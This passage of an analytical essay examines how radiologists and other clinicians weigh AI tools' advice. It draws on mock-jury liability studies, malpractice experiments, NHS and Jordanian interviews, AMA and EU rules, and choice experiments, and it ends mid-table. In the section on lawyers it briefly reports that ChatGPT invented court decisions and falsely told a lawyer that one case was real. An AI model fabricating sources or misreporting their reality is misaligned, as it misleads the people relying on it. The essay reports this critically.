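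Saving the interpretation did not make the AI more accurate. Researchers Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird thought the radiologists might have been afraid. Baird pointed out that a radiologist could be right to disagree with the AI 100 times, but a lawyer could still find the one mistake in the file.

People may follow an AI tool's advice without trusting it, so trust is hard to infer from behaviour. If a hospital began to save the tool's outputs, its radiologists might agree with the tool more often, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that they had come to trust it. Melissa Beebe's blood draw would also have looked like reliance on the sepsis alert, although she didn't believe the alert.

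Whether accountability helps depends on what people have to answer for. Radiologists who must justify every disagreement with the tool, but never an agreement, have a reason to agree. If they had to justify a sample of both, they would have more reason to get the diagnosis right.

### What mock jurors decided

The radiologists' fear has some basis. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes two experiments by Baird, Bernstein and colleagues, with 652 and 682 American adults. Each participant read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about an AI tool.

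| What participants were told | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants sided with the patient about 17 percentage points more often when the AI had found the bleed than when they heard nothing about AI. When the AI had missed it, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% of those who heard nothing about AI. That difference could easily be chance, so the AI's miss did not reliably protect the radiologist.

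Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the differences were 7 and 6 points, and could be due to chance with roughly 130 people in each group. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two outcomes as differing in severity.

The disclosed rates are realistic because they are close to the head-scan tool's own. When one scan in ten shows a bleed, 1.2% of that tool's all-clears are wrong and half of its flags are false alarms. But it is not obvious that both rates should count in the radiologist's favour. The low error rate for all-clears fairly supports the defence, because a bleed missed by a tool whose all-clears are almost always right was probably hard to see. But a 50% false alarm rate means that a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again before ruling one out.

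Participants may have been correcting an even worse assumption. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people often think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Someone who believes this would see no excuse for dismissing an AI's flag.

Hindsight probably contributes too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review from before these tools were common, quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to the jurors. An AI tool's correct flag points out the abnormality in advance, and the jurors don't see the flags on other patients' scans that the same radiologist was right to dismiss.

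Participants each responded on their own to a short written case. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, so the percentages are not a reliable forecast of verdicts. The comparisons between groups are more informative.

### Reading the scan twice

The order of work can also affect how jurors see a mistake. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), 282 people read about a 50-year-old with a suspected stroke. The AI correctly flagged a bleed, but the radiologist saw none. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

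In one group's case, the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, and 106 of 142 participants (75%) found a breach of duty. In the other group's case, the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI's result and then with it, and 74 of 140 participants (53%) found a breach.

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and the patient suffered the same harm. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who read the scan twice had done both. It also didn't test a case in which both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed.

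Reading twice may also be good practice because it leaves a record of the radiologist's first answer, which a hospital needs to judge whether the tool is changing decisions for the better. But a second reading takes time, and the experiment shows only that it affects jurors. A hospital could gain the legal benefit from a hurried second reading and still miss as many bleeds as before.

### When the AI departs from standard care

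A detector is used to answer the same question a radiologist answers, but other tools recommend treatments that may differ from what most physicians would choose. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law, which favours standard care, would discourage physicians from following such advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this concern on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

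Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient came to harm in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

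| Dose the patient received | AI's recommendation | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

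All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept a standard recommendation than to reject one. When the recommendation was non-standard, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily impede medical AI.

The US averages show why non-standard advice makes so little difference. A decision scored 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose it was. The standard dose scored 0.29 points higher than the non-standard one, with or without the AI's backing. A physician who follows non-standard advice therefore gains 0.42 points for agreeing with the AI and loses 0.29 for departing from standard care, a net gain of only 0.13. The equivalence arises because American participants gave the AI's backing only slightly more weight than standard practice, not because they ignored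 the AI.

The claim of equivalence is also weaker for the German physicians than for the US adults. Among the US adults, the data are compatible with an advantage of up to 0.36 points for accepting non-standard advice, which is half the effect for standard advice. Among the physicians, the advantage could be as large as 0.67 points, almost the same as their effect for standard advice. The physician sample was too small to rule out a preference for following the AI.

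Even the least popular decision scored above the midpoint of the scale in every group, so participants were not eager to condemn anyone. They judged a single case, in which the hospital had already adopted the system. The ratings might well have been different if the hospital had no such system and the physician had consulted a chatbot on a phone.

Both the mock-jury studies and this experiment found that disagreeing with an AI can count against a physician. Some physicians will respond by ordering more tests. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that Bernstein expects more of this "defensive medicine". A follow-up scan protects the radiologist, but it makes the patient anxious and somebody else usually pays for it.

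### Chest X-rays in Glasgow

Professionals may worry less about liability once they have used a tool. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed 16 NHS staff before their hospitals introduced software that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays. At least five months after the software arrived, they reinterviewed 14 of the staff, including seven radiologists.

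Before using the software, users saw liability as the main ethical and legal concern. One radiologist said it was making a few people feel "slightly vulnerable". Afterwards, some said they had been wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They came to think that liability would be no more of an issue than it already was, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier X-rays, which the software could not.

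The radiologists became less worried about disagreeing with the software while they learned how often they had good reason to. Their confidence in it didn't rise in the same way. Three of them had no confidence in its ability to detect lung cancer, and one had found several cancers that it had missed.

Some radiologists still changed their behaviour because of the software. One sometimes asked a colleague for a second opinion on an X-ray they would have called normal if the software had not marked it as abnormal. Another estimated that questioning the flags might cut the number of X-rays reported in a week from 1,500 to 1,400, although more than 90% of the flags were not significant. These extra checks may have come from ordinary caution rather than fear of a lawsuit, but they took time even when the radiologists doubted the software.

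The interviews show how a few radiologists felt but don't show how a court would treat them. Most staff who refused to use the software didn't take part. The setting also matters because the NHS normally pays damages for its employees' mistakes, so a radiologist in Glasgow has less to fear than one in private practice in the United States.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have more experience with lawyers' AI errors than with doctors'. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

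The penalties have since become harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and referred them to the state bar, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. The judge reasoned that fines and embarrassment had not stopped the problem.

Lawyers were already answerable for every brief they filed, so a lack of accountability does not explain these errors. The New York lawyer did not know that a chatbot could make up a case. Accountability gives people a reason to check, but they also need to know what can go wrong. By 2025, ignorance of this risk was a less credible excuse, and haste is a more likely explanation.

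It seems fair to hold lawyers responsible for an AI tool's citation errors because they can look up a citation in a legal database within minutes. Physicians often can't check a tool's output so easily. For example, they have no comparable database for checking a risk score based on several hundred variables.

### The rules in December 2026

US law on medical AI is still mostly undecided. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what the systems do. But other experts told Bettelheim that few precedents exist on how AI changes malpractice in a field like radiology. The Alabama heart-screening case favoured the developer.

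The American Medical Association wants legislators to settle who is accountable for errors. In October it published a governance framework for AI that performs clinical functions, which Kallur summarises in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Under this framework, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The association released a liability framework on October 29. In it, the association divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which determine which party covers the other's legal losses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

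On November 9, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a lobbying policy on AI tools. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that, under the policy, physicians should not be liable for not using an AI tool or for declining its recommendation. If a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable. Bettelheim adds that the policy would protect physicians who use a product as intended, require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and hold hospitals, insurers or vendors responsible for harm from tools they require physicians to use.

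None of this is law, and the policy seems to go further than the October principle justifies. Its combined protections could cover both a radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear and one who dismisses a correct flag, yet a radiologist who can see the scan and overrule the tool has a good deal of control. A statute would have to say whether a careless dismissal still counts as negligence. The policy is stronger on mandatory tools, because there the hospital has taken away some of the physician's choice.

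Other groups also prefer that someone else be responsible. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring duties that apply regardless of a product's actual risk.

KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that California enacted a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. The law is relevant to situations like Beebe's, which arose at a California hospital. But a right to use their judgement does not by itself protect clinicians from being sued over the result.

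The European Union has dealt with oversight and compensation in separate laws. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Many AI-based medical devices count as high-risk. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to such devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028. The duties do not yet bind hospitals under either timetable.

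The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Makers can also be liable for defects that their updates introduce.

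Under the directive, a maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A licence that leaves final decisions to doctors, like the one in Alabama, therefore could not by itself defeat a patient's claim. The maker could still argue that the tool worked properly and the doctor misused it.

### The moral crumple zone

Oversight rules keep a person in charge of the decision, and that person may take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

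One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the light meant the valve was closed, and they received much of the blame for the accident.

Something similar may be happening in medicine. In a JAMA Health Forum article that Bettelheim quotes, researchers at Johns Hopkins argue that people see clinicians as controlling the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They note that physicians were consistently viewed as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

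The mock-jury results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. When the AI found the bleed, the radiologist had a warning and could have prevented the harm, so the extra blame did not come from a failure of the AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, which is the fairer test, participants blamed the radiologist about as often as when they heard nothing about AI. But participants had no option to blame the vendor, so the experiment can't show how they would have divided responsibility.

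It is unfair to blame a user who lacked the information, time or authority to prevent an error. A physician may lack information. The American Medical Association gives the example of an AI recommendation that looks plausible but rests on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to verify. Beebe had the information but, as Beebe understood the rules, lacked the authority. A radiologist with 90 seconds for each scan lacks time, and the hospital that set the schedule should be accountable for that.

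One reply to Elish is that people who work with these tools do catch errors, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did with faulty risk scores. If nobody held such staff responsible, they might stop checking for errors. Some respondents to a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, feared the reverse of the moral crumple zone, in which clinicians would begin to blame AI for their own mistakes.

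Another reply is that patients want a person, not a vendor's legal department, to answer to them. But a physician can explain what happened without also having to pay compensation. The law could let the patient claim from the hospital, which would then recover the vendor's share if the software was at fault. Patients would not have to work out who caused the error, although small hospitals might struggle to recover anything from a large vendor.

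A hospital can test whether it is asking too much of its radiologists by slipping scans with known tool errors into their ordinary workload and counting how many errors they catch at their usual pace. If nine out of ten radiologists miss the same error, it is hardly fair to blame any one of the nine, and the hospital would have to change the schedule or the tool to prevent further misses.

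## How the factors combine

A hospital that decides to replace its tool may find that no candidate is good on every count. Suppose the radiologist's department has two offers and scores each from 0 to 10:

| | Transparency | Track record | Contextual fit | Accountability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| Tool B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Tool A has good documentation and an excellent record, and it suits the department, but its contract makes the hospital and its staff responsible for every error. Tool B is mediocre on every factor. The table has no column for domain expertise because the same radiologists would use either tool.

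### Sums, vetoes and interactions

If the department adds up the scores, it will choose A. In a sum, strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another, and the department can give extra weight to the factors it cares about most.

Under a veto, a single low score rules a tool out. If the department rejects any tool that scores below 4 on any factor, it will choose B, however much A's track record improves.

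In an interaction, one factor changes how much another counts. For example, a tool's record at other hospitals means little if their patients were very different from the department's. The department could allow for this by multiplying the tool's record score by its fit score and dividing by 10. Raising the record score from 5 to 9 would then add 3.6 points if the fit score is 9, but only 0.8 if it is 2.

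One choice is rarely enough to show which rule someone is using. A radiologist who picks B may be vetoing A over its low accountability score, or may just be counting accountability double, which gives A 29 points and B 30. The department could test this by asking about an improved A that scores 10 on everything except accountability. Double weighting favours the improved A by 32 to 30, while a radiologist with a veto still picks B. A radiologist who multiplies all four scores together also picks B (1,296 to 1,000), so a strong interaction between the factors can look like a veto.

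A veto makes most sense when one failure makes the other scores irrelevant. If a tool has never processed a child's scan, its excellent record with adults is no use to a children's hospital. A bad contract is a weaker reason for a veto because it doesn't make the tool's flags less accurate. The hospital could perhaps insure itself against the errors and count the premium as part of A's price.

### How blame changes the threshold

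On shift, the radiologist has to decide whether to follow a particular output. Let p be the chance that the output is right, B the gain from following a right output, and C the loss from following a wrong one, both compared with rejecting it. Following the output gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile if

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose the tool flags a faint spot on the scan of a patient who takes blood thinners, and the radiologist can't tell whether it is blood. If the radiologist reports a bleed, the emergency team will reverse the blood thinner, which helps if there is a bleed but could cause a clot if there isn't. If the benefit of acting on a correct flag is B = 1 and the harm of acting on a wrong one is C = 4, the radiologist should report a bleed only if the flag has more than an 80% chance of being right. Taking a second look at the scan does far less harm if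 the flag is wrong. With C = 0.1, a second look is justified if the flag has more than a 9% chance of being right.

Transparency, track record, fit and expertise mostly help the radiologist estimate p. Accountability can change the threshold while p stays the same. If rejecting a right flag also brings blame worth 3, following a right flag gains 1 + 3 = 4, and the threshold falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 50%. The radiologist now follows flags they would have rejected before, although their opinion of the tool has not changed.

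| What brings blame worth 3 | Follow the output if its chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Rejecting a right output | 50% |
| Following a wrong output | 88% |
| Either of these mistakes | 64% |
| Rejecting any output, right or wrong | 20% |

The last row resembles the sepsis protocol as Melissa Beebe understood it. If every refusal has a downside for staff, they will follow even outputs that are probably wrong.

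A radiologist who fears blame for rejecting correct flags will follow a flag that has a 60% chance of being right, but this lower threshold doesn't benefit the patient. If following a correct flag helps the patient by 1 unit and following a wrong one harms them by 4, the average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.

The mock-jury experiments suggest that the fear of such blame is realistic, and some clinicians expect to be blamed whether the AI is right or wrong. A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* imagined disagreeing with an AI before a bad outcome. People would ask why the cardiologist hadn't followed the AI if it turned out to be right, and the cardiologist would still bear the responsibility if it was wrong.

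A threshold also makes the factors interact. At the trauma centre 79% of flags are right, and at the emergency department 32% are. With a threshold of 80%, a radiologist with no evidence besides the flag would not follow it at either site. If blame lowered the threshold to 50%, the radiologist would follow flags at the trauma centre but still reject them at the emergency department. A researcher who studied only the emergency department could conclude that accountability has no effect on reliance.

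### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, participants choose between AI tools whose features vary at random, and researchers estimate from many such choices how much each feature matters. Participants have to give up some features to get others, whereas people who are asked directly what matters can say that everything does.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. An AI would diagnose it from a photograph. Each participant saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair.

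| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
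| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration | Not approved | 11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | 11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | 7.8 |

Local certification had the least influence on participants' choices, although testing a tool at a hospital gives the best evidence of how well it works there. Participants were no less likely to choose an AI trained mostly on data from white, wealthy men than one whose training data was not described. Perhaps they assumed the worst when they were told nothing about the data.

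If these effects add up, all three approvals together are worth 30 points, almost as much as the whole range of performance. But someone already reassured by federal approval might get little further reassurance from a Mayo Clinic certificate. Bracic and colleagues point out that their averages don't show the effect of any particular combination.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of this kind. Effectiveness, such as diagnostic accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 contexts the studies covered. In decision support, however, usability features came first in four of seven contexts. Among 362 clinicians in Ghana, how users interact with the tool mattered most and effectiveness mattered least.

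Most of the 27 studies surveyed patients or the public, who would not use the tools themselves. Their preferences may influence which tools a hospital buys, but they are poor evidence of how a radiologist weighs an alert from the tool.

### What professionals chose

Von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, had 114 German radiologists make ten choices, each between two AI tools and neither. To compare the features, they gave each level of a feature a score based on how much it attracted the radiologists, then calculated

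importance of a feature = range of its scores ÷ sum of the ranges for all features

Time savings accounted for 38%, the tool's application (such as marking lesions or shortening scans) for 32%, quality for 22% and the type of company selling it for 8%. The radiologists would pay about €5.16 more per scan for a tool that made diagnosis 50% faster rather than 10% faster. They would pay about €3.02 more for a tool that found anomalies they would miss even on long inspection.

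These radiologists wrote an average of 43 reports a day, and three-quarters worked outside hospitals, where German insurers pay by volume, so a tool that saves them time also earns them money. The percentages leave out price, which had a wider range of scores than any other feature. The experiment therefore measured what radiologists would buy, and someone can buy a tool to save time while still checking every output.

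Radiologists in the United States seem to have put accuracy first. In *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022), 66 of them chose between tools for detecting breast cancer and between tools for predicting it. For both kinds of tool, Zhang and colleagues list effectiveness as the most important feature and the format of the results as the least important. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI but with a catch*, the radiologists preferred a balance of sensitivity and specificity, and wanted to see the AI's marks only after reading the mammogram themselves.

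Workflow mattered most to the 109 Dutch trauma surgeons in *Developing mHealth to the Context and Valuation of Injured Patients and Professionals*. Connecting an app to the hospital's medical records multiplied the odds that they would choose it by 3.33. Using AI to personalise patients' rehabilitation multiplied the odds by 1.36, the smallest effect of any feature. But the app was meant to inform and support patients, so the result shows more about what surgeons want from hospital software than about how they judge advice.

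Crop advisers, who help farmers decide what to plant and how much to irrigate and fertilise, faced a choice closer to the radiologist's. In *Harnessing discrete choice experiments to elicit preferred configurations of trustworthy AI*, Zia, Gardezi and colleagues (2026) offered 771 of them a basic, a mid-range and an advanced AI tool, or none. The advisers chose the basic tool about 45% of the time, the mid-range one 19%, the advanced one 10% and none 26%.

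Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised the odds that advisers would choose a tool by 4.4%, and each extra dollar per acre per year lowered them by 3.9%. A point of accuracy was therefore worth about $1.10 per acre per year. The advanced tool was 19 to 29 points more accurate than the basic one but cost $58 to $80 more, so accuracy alone could not have justified its price. The advisers also valued its more detailed maps.

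Who owned the farm's data had no significant effect, but the experiment tested this poorly. The mid-range tool always gave the company sole ownership, and the advanced tool always shared ownership with the user. Zia and colleagues say they varied the features independently, but the advanced tool was also the most expensive and most accurate in every task, so the effect of ownership is hard to separate from the effects of the three tools' other differences.

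Trust had a clearer effect. Advisers rated how strongly they agreed that they were unsure whether to trust such recommendations. For each step up that scale, their odds of choosing each tool over no tool were 35% to 40% lower.

### Leaving out the worst option

The German experiment doesn't establish that radiologists care more about speed than quality, because it included only two levels of quality, as good as the radiologist and better. Von Wedel and Hagist had originally included "worse", but dropped it because the radiologists who helped design the study avoided every tool described that way, whatever else it offered.

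"Worse" quality looks like a veto, and removing it from the study changed the weights. On the study's scale, "better" scored 0.24 and "same" scored −0.24. If "worse" had stayed in and scored −2, the importance of quality would have risen from 22% to 57% and that of time savings would have fallen from 38% to 21%, without any change in what the radiologists wanted. The original result means that once a tool is at least as good as they are, radiologists would rather it saved time than found more.

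The same problem may explain a disagreement between two surveys of the public. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, found that 596 people in Singapore gave the most weight to who is responsible for the AI's suggestions (31.5%) and whether someone can explain them (27.7%). They gave quality only about 9% of the weight, whereas performance came first in the American survey. But the worst AI in the Singapore survey was as good as a doctor, while the American survey included one worse than a general practitioner.

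If the American scale had also started at "about as good as a general practitioner", the range for performance would have been roughly 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), so a clinician's presence, at 18.4 points, would have mattered more. The two countries may therefore differ less than the rankings suggest.

### Why averages hide vetoes

Leaving the worst option in would not be enough to reveal a veto, because these experiments mostly report averages. Imagine two groups of 100 people choosing between two visits, only one of which includes a clinician. In the first group, 20 people refuse any visit without a clinician, and the other 80 don't care, so about half of them pick the visit with a clinician anyway. In the second group, everyone has a mild preference for a clinician and picks that visit 60% of the time. The average is about 60% in both groups, so it doesn't show that 20 people in the first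 group have a veto.

For the 20 people with a veto, a clinician raises the chance of choosing a visit from 25% to 75%. When both visits or neither have a clinician, these people choose on other grounds and pick each visit half the time. This 50-point effect averages 10 points across the whole group. In the group with mild preferences, a clinician raises everyone's chance of choosing a visit from 45% to 55%, which is also 10 points.

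A hospital planning to remove the clinician would need to know which group its patients resembled, because a somewhat more accurate AI could win back people with a mild preference, but nothing would win back the 20 with a veto. By the same arithmetic, the 18.4 points in the American survey could mean that 37% of people always insist on a clinician and the rest are indifferent, or that everyone picks the clinician 68% of the time.

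Looking at each person's choices helps only a little when there are so few. In six pairs of visits, a participant would see about three in which only one visit had a clinician. Someone who didn't care about having a clinician would still have a one-in-eight chance of choosing the clinician all three times, and so would look like someone who rejects any visit without one. The American survey also didn't let participants refuse both visits.

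In the crop advisers' experiment, participants could choose "none" instead of an AI tool, but their reasons for doing so are unclear. In three of the five tasks, the basic tool was free and the survey listed it as no more accurate than using no tool. Advisers who chose "none" may have objected to AI on principle or seen no benefit in using the tool.

Some researchers look for groups of people who choose in similar ways. Hendrix, Hauber and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, studied American primary care providers, who refer women for mammograms. For 41% of them, sensitivity was more than twice as important as any other feature. Another 24% wanted a radiologist to confirm every image, and 35% gave most features similar weight. Averaging the groups would hide the 24%, who seem to rule out autonomous AI whatever its other features. The other 76% would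 let an AI filter out mammograms it found probably clear, without a radiologist confirming them.

The trauma surgeons' study shows how much such differences can matter. A model that gave all surgeons the same weights predicted that they would choose a modestly priced app with their two favourite features 49% of the time, while a model that let the weights vary between surgeons predicted 76%.

### Explainability or accuracy?

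People sometimes rank explainability above accuracy and sometimes do the opposite. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes a dermatology survey in which patients gave explainability 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the gap was wider, at 29.5% to 16.0%. The paper also describes a British citizens' jury, in which ordinary people heard evidence and discussed it before answering. When they had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable system, 86% to 92% chose accuracy in health care. In other areas, such as criminal justice, they preferred explainability.

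The two studies asked different questions. Like the German radiologists' weights, the dermatology percentages depend on which levels of accuracy and explainability the survey offered. If every tool was fairly accurate, accuracy would have made little difference to people's choices. The jury had to choose directly between accuracy and explainability.

In an American experiment that Toh and colleagues cite, participants said that being able to interpret an AI mattered more when the stakes were high. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they chose accuracy in those same high-stakes cases. People may want explanations partly as evidence that a tool is accurate, and need them less once someone tells them that it is. A person who can't check the accuracy figure has more reason to keep asking for an explanation.

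A minimum requirement for explainability could also reconcile the results. In the dermatology survey, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions. Those patients could still prefer accuracy to further explanation once a tool meets that requirement. But if the jury's less explainable system was completely opaque, at most 14% of jurors can have held such a requirement. I suspect many of the 41.6% would have accepted an AI they couldn't trace if the alternative had been a less accurate diagnosis.

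In health care, a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, and later tests will often show whether it was right. In criminal justice, a defendant is also entitled to reasons they can challenge, and if they stay in prison, nobody may ever find out whether a prediction that they would reoffend was correct.

### Conditional trust in Jordan

The 22 health professionals interviewed in Jordan mostly talked about conditions that a tool would have to meet, including local validation, their institution's endorsement and clear accountability. None of them knew of a Jordanian law on the clinical use of AI. Many said that without clear rules on liability, they would keep to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended.

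As stated, that is a veto, since no degree of accuracy would make up for the missing rules. It could also be a very high threshold. If following a wrong recommendation might end a physician's career, C could be 99 times B, and the physician should then follow the AI only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. With today's tools, a veto and a very high threshold would mostly lead to the same behaviour. If a tool became accurate enough, only the physician with a threshold would start to follow it.

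Other answers fit the idea of a threshold better than that of a veto. One participant was comfortable with an AI flagging an abnormal heart tracing but not with one choosing a drug, because "Flagging creates a conversation. Prescribing closes it." Someone will look at a flagged tracing again, so a false alarm does little harm, but a wrong prescription may reach the patient.

The interviews also suggest that expertise changes how much other factors matter. A senior oncology nurse could not evaluate an algorithm and would trust one on the strength of the hospital's verification alone. An emergency physician in the second year of practice found the idea of an AI reassuring, like a silent supervisor. An endocrinologist with 22 years' experience wanted AI to be used by people who know enough to notice when it is wrong. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees worried that an AI would present its errors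 with confidence, partly because junior staff might not feel able to question them.

An infectious disease specialist might not rely on an AI tool with a good record if it fits local conditions poorly. Antibiotic resistance in Jordan differs from that in the United States, so an AI trained on American prescribing might recommend the wrong drug in Jordan even if it had performed well in the United States.

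People can easily state a condition in an interview because they don't have to turn down a useful tool that fails to meet it. Some participants had used AI or similar software, while others were imagining it, and one general practitioner had never seen AI in a clinic. The participants' conditions might soften with experience, as the Glasgow radiologists' worries about liability did.

### Testing combinations directly

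Researchers can test whether factors interact by using a factorial vignette, a written case in which two or more factors vary independently. For example, physicians might read about a tool that either has or lacks local validation, under rules that either do or don't make liability clear. Suppose 20% would use the tool with neither factor present and 30% with either one alone. If the effects simply add, 40% would use it with both. If 70% would, each factor has a much larger effect when the other is present. The Jordanian interviews suggest an interaction of this kind.

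The chemotherapy experiment on malpractice used this design, varying the dose and the AI's recommendation. Among American adults, the two effects simply added together. German physicians rated a decision that matched the AI's recommendation as 0.24 points more reasonable when the dose was standard and 0.76 points more reasonable when it was non-standard. That difference could be an interaction, but with only 248 physicians it could also be chance. The physicians were also judging a colleague's decision rather than making their own.

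*Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned experiment on physicians' own decisions. It would vary the clinical risk, the AI's result and the amount of information about the AI, then measure whether physicians accept and use the tool. This design could show whether information matters more when the risk is high, but it would also need to vary liability to test what the Jordanian professionals said.

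In qualitative comparative analysis, researchers record which conditions each hospital met and whether its staff relied on the tool, then look for combinations of conditions that always accompany reliance. If staff never relied on a tool where liability rules were unclear, even when it was accurate, transparent and locally validated, that would be evidence that unclear liability acts as a veto. Testing this requires both hospitals that meet every condition except clear liability and hospitals with clear rules to compare them with, so it can't be done within a country where no hospital has clear rules.

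## How accurate the judgement is

Users combine the five factors in different ways to form an opinion of the tool, and researchers can test how good that opinion is in two ways. In a ranking test, they check whether users think more highly of better tools. In a case test, they check whether users follow a single tool when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, as appropriate reliance requires.

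Users can correctly judge which of two tools is more accurate and still be unable to recognize when the better tool is wrong. Suppose a radiologist knows that the department's new tool is right on 90% of scans and the old one was right on 60%, and rightly prefers the new one. These figures are the same for every scan, so the radiologist can't use them to work out which 10% the new tool gets wrong. That requires information that varies from scan to scan, such as the radiologist's own reading, an earlier scan of the same patient or the tool's accuracy on similar cases.

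### Two radiologists with the same score

Suppose a trusting radiologist and a sceptical one answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with a tool that is right on 85 of them. Rejecting the tool's answer means giving the opposite one, so a radiologist who rejects a wrong answer gets the question right.

| | Trusting radiologist | Sceptical radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 85) | 80 | 71 |
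| Right outputs rejected | 5 | 14 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 15) | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 3 | 12 |
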